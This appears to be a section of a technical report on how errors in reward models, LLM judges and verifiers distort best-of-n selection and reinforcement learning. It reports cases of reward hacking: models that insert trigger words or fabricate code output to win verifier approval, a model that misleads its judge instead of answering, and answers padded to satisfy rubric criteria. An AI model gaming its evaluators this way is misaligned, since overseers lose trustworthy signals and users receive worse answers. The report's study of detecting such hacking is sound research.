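Better accuracy on comparisons doesn't guarantee better responses. Flipping-aware DPO improved accuracy far more than win rate. In *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, added label noise slightly raised one DPO variant's test accuracy while its win rate fell. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model that ranks every response correctly can train a worse model than a less accurate reward model does. This can happen when the reward model scores the responses almost equally, which gives reinforcement learning little signal to learn from.

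The developer should therefore also have people compare responses from the robustly trained model with responses from a model trained by plain DPO on the same labels. The prompts should cover every difficulty group, and the raters shouldn't know which model wrote which response.

Beating the starting model is weaker evidence, because training can help even when the reward is meaningless. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of errors in automatically computed rewards. In one of these studies, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse. Researchers disagree about the cause. One explanation is that the Qwen model had already seen many of the test problems. Training a control model on randomly assigned labels would show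 how much of an improvement comes from the labels.

### Picking the best of several responses

Best-of-n sampling tests a judge's effect on responses without training a model. A model writes n responses to a prompt, and the judge picks one as the output. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) used 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, each with four responses from Llama models and a reference score for every response. GPT-5 scored the responses one at a time from 0 to 100.

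Across all responses, GPT-5's scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference scores. Among responses to the same prompt, the correlation was only 0.27. Most of the variation in both sets of scores was between prompts, since some prompts get better responses than others from every model. A judge can detect these differences between prompts without being able to tell which of four responses to the same prompt is best.

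Landesberg measures the usefulness of the choice as

recovery = (quality of the judge's pick − quality of a random pick) / (quality of the best response − quality of a random pick)

Best-of-four selection with GPT-5 recovered 21.0% of the possible gain. GPT-5 picked the best response 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

In the idealised case where scores and quality both follow normal distributions, recovery equals the correlation within a prompt, ρ, because a response that scores z standard deviations above its prompt's average is on average ρz standard deviations better in quality. This would give a recovery of 27%. Ties probably explain part of the shortfall, because GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores and gave two responses to the same prompt the same score 67% of the time.

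Asking GPT-5 to compare two responses directly removed most of the ties. On 7,000 pairs, the tie rate fell from 59.8% to 3.9%, and best-of-two recovery rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. Accuracy was 66.3% on pairs with small quality gaps and 94.1% on pairs with large ones. The recovery figures are somewhat inflated because 500 of the pairs included a deliberately unhelpful response.

Pairwise judging did worse than individual scoring in a stricter best-of-four test, where the judge compared all six pairs for each prompt. With GPT-4.1-mini on 100 prompts, recovery was 26.2% from individual scores and 12.3% from pairs. With GPT-5 on 40 prompts, it was 79.8% and 68.6%, respectively. These samples are small, and GPT-5's 79.8% is too far above its 21.0% in the main test for the two results to be comparable.

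Easy comparisons can hide a judge's weakness. When Landesberg added the unhelpful responses to the main test, the overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82 and recovery rose from 21.0% to 67.2%, although GPT-5 was no better at telling similar responses apart.

### How optimization enlarges consistent errors

Suppose 10% of a model's responses have a flaw, and the reward wrongly scores every flawed response above every sound one. Best-of-n then picks a flawed response whenever the sample contains at least one, which happens with probability 1 − 0.9ⁿ. The table compares this reward with one that gives an undeserved bonus to a random 10% of responses and one that always ranks flawed responses last.

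| Responses sampled | Flaw mistaken for a merit | Random bonus | Flaw ranked last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 4 | 34% | 10% | 0.01% |
| 16 | 81% | 10% | under 0.01% |

The random bonus makes selection less useful but doesn't favour flawed responses, so their share stays at 10%. The consistent error makes flawed responses more common as n grows.

Reinforcement learning has a similar effect. By the earlier result for training with a penalty, if a flawed response earns 1 more reward than a sound one, training multiplies the odds of a flawed response by e^(1/β). If 10% of responses are flawed before training, the share rises to 23% when β is 1, 45% when β is 0.5 and over 99.9% when β is 0.1.

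Best-of-n weights each response in proportion to U^(n−1), where U is the share of responses that score below it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) uses this to show that a flaw becomes more common if it is overrepresented among the highest-scoring responses, even if flawed responses don't always score highest. An audit of typical responses could miss such a flaw if most flawed responses score poorly and only a few score very well.

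When the reward is a yes-or-no verdict, wrongly accepting bad responses does more lasting harm than wrongly rejecting good ones. Let p be the share of responses that are correct, a the share of wrong responses that the reward accepts, and b the share of correct responses that it rejects. With a large enough sample, the chance that an accepted response is correct is

p(1 − b) / (p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a)

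If 20% of responses are correct, and the reward accepts all of those and 10% of the wrong ones, then 71% of the accepted responses are correct. Drawing more responses can't raise that share. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) concludes that drawing more responses fully makes up for wrong rejections, but this is strictly true only if the reward never accepts a wrong response. In the example, rejecting half of the correct responses would lower the share to 56%.

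The risk of accepting a bad response is highest on hard prompts. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) shows that when good responses are rare, this risk grows with n, the number of responses sampled.

### Random and systematic errors in reinforcement learning

Researchers have also tested this contrast by training models with faulty verifiers. Random errors often do modest damage. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0% on MATH-500 after training with rewards flipped on 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% after training with correct rewards. Llama-3.1-8B, however, collapsed when rewards were flipped on 30% of the questions.

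*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) varied the rates of random false acceptances and false rejections in a programming task. The peak score on unit tests was 0.892 with both rates at 5%, 0.869 at 30% and 0.781 at 50%. At 50%, the verdicts don't depend on whether the code is correct, so a model can probably score about 0.78 without any useful information from the verifier.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared random verifier errors with consistent ones. They trained OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-1.7B on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. With a correct verifier, both models' accuracy rose from about 20% to about 90%. The researchers then added one kind of error at a time.

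| Error added to the verifier | Result |
|---|---|
| Random false acceptances or rejections | Slower learning, usually with similar final accuracy |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | Slower learning, with similar final accuracy |
| Rejects correct answers written in English | A longer delay |
| Accepts wrong answers close to the right number | Stalls below normal accuracy |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | Stalls at 64.3% |
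| Accepts any response containing "python" | Collapses to 0.6% |

The two trigger words had different effects because they came with different response patterns. The "Certainly" model added the word to mostly correct reasoning, while the "python" model wrote code it couldn't run and made up the output.

Egashira and colleagues measure a trigger's conditional advantage, which is how much better or worse than average the responses containing it score under a correct verifier. Common triggers led to collapse when their conditional advantage was negative and to a plateau when it was positive. Rare triggers with a negative conditional advantage tended to disappear before the model learned to use them.

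The verifier's error rate before training was a poor predictor of the trained model's performance. A verifier that accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer made fewer errors at the start than one that accepted them on both sides, but training with it produced worse models. The one-sided errors probably pushed the models towards answers that were consistently too high or too low.

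Using the correct verifier on every tenth step largely prevented runs from stalling, but preventing collapse required using it on every second step. In most cases the model kept producing the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning, so testing accuracy alone would not detect the trigger.

Some consistent errors don't grow. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, weak unit tests inflated the training reward, but accuracy on separate tests barely changed. Another study in the survey replaced correct reference answers with the model's own mistakes. Replacing 10% of the answers lowered accuracy by 1.5 points and replacing all of them lowered it by 9.8 points, but neither caused the collapse seen with the "python" trigger. An error can also cancel out if it affects all responses alike. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, reward models trained on consistently shifted ratings performed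 about as well as those trained on the original ones.

These results apply most directly to training in which the model keeps writing new responses for a verifier to score. A model trained with DPO on a fixed dataset can learn a bias already in the labels, but it can't try new ways to get favorable labels from the judge. It can do so if the developer repeatedly samples new responses from it and has the same judge label them.

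### Training against a language model judge

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions. A judge checked each response against a list of criteria, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met. The judge was GPT-4o-mini in one set of runs and the more accurate gpt-oss-120b in the other. They used a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 only to score the responses in testing.

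With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, the training reward rose sharply while the panel's score levelled off. At each checkpoint, the researchers measured the share of criteria newly marked as met that all three panel members rejected. In medicine, this share rose from 39% to 65% during training. With gpt-oss-120b, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. Before training, GPT-4o-mini had wrongly marked criteria as met in only 10.3% of its medical verdicts. That figure has a different denominator, but an audit of the starting model's responses would not have revealed how many of the later gains were false.

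The better judge still rewarded worse responses, because the criteria were incomplete. The panel preferred the trained medical model's responses to the starting model's on 85.8% of prompts when it used the criteria, but preferred the starting model's on 78.4% when it judged overall quality without them. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. Criteria that rewarded including something carried about 90% of the weight, so longer answers had more ways to score.

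A stronger test judge isn't always a safeguard. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained small Qwen3 judges to imitate gpt-oss-120b, then used them to train other models. Models trained with judges that answered without reasoning came close to the maximum training score, while gpt-oss-120b's ratings of them fell. Larger judges delayed this fall but didn't prevent it.

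When the judges used in training had learned from gpt-oss-120b's reasoning, gpt-oss-120b's own ratings of the trained models rose too. But when the researchers read more than 100 responses from one of these models, they found that it consistently misled the judge instead of answering the request. The same model scored 89.6% on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, where GPT-4.1 was the judge. gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1, which had no direct part in training the model, therefore gave high ratings to responses that people could easily see were bad.

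### Signs of failure

If the training judge's scores rise while independent ratings stay flat or fall, this suggests that the model is exploiting the judge's errors. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) checks for this every 20 training steps by scoring the same responses with the training judge and a stronger judge from another family. A fixed bias shifts all of a judge's scores by the same amount, so it can't make one judge's scores rise while the other's fall. A preference for long answers, however, adds more to the score as responses grow. If both judges share that preference, both sets of scores can rise while quality falls, so people need to rate some of the responses.

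The checks have to continue throughout training. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a testbed that gives judges known biases. Gupta and Joshi report that models learned to exploit six of the eight biases, the earliest after 68 steps and the latest after 478, so a single test at step 50 would have missed all six.

Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that doesn't require a second judge. They had the trained model write responses with the criteria in its prompt, then measured how much less probability the model assigned to those responses when the criteria were removed. This gap should shrink as the model learns to meet the criteria unprompted. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the gap stopped shrinking within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, while the training reward kept rising. The method can't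 reveal missing criteria, since it uses the same list of criteria as the training.

Growing response length is also worth investigating. In Mahmoud and colleagues' runs, responses became much longer and contained more factual claims, including more incorrect ones. A developer can compare average length across checkpoints and have people check whether the added material is correct and useful.

Accuracy can also fall in one difficulty group while the average stays the same. With the invented dataset's proportions, a 3-point gain on easy comparisons offsets an 18-point loss on conflict comparisons. Gupta and Joshi describe a real case in which models trained on their own majority answers. Average accuracy held steady or rose, but the models lost the ability to solve 21.6% of the problems and learned to solve only 0.7% that they had previously failed.
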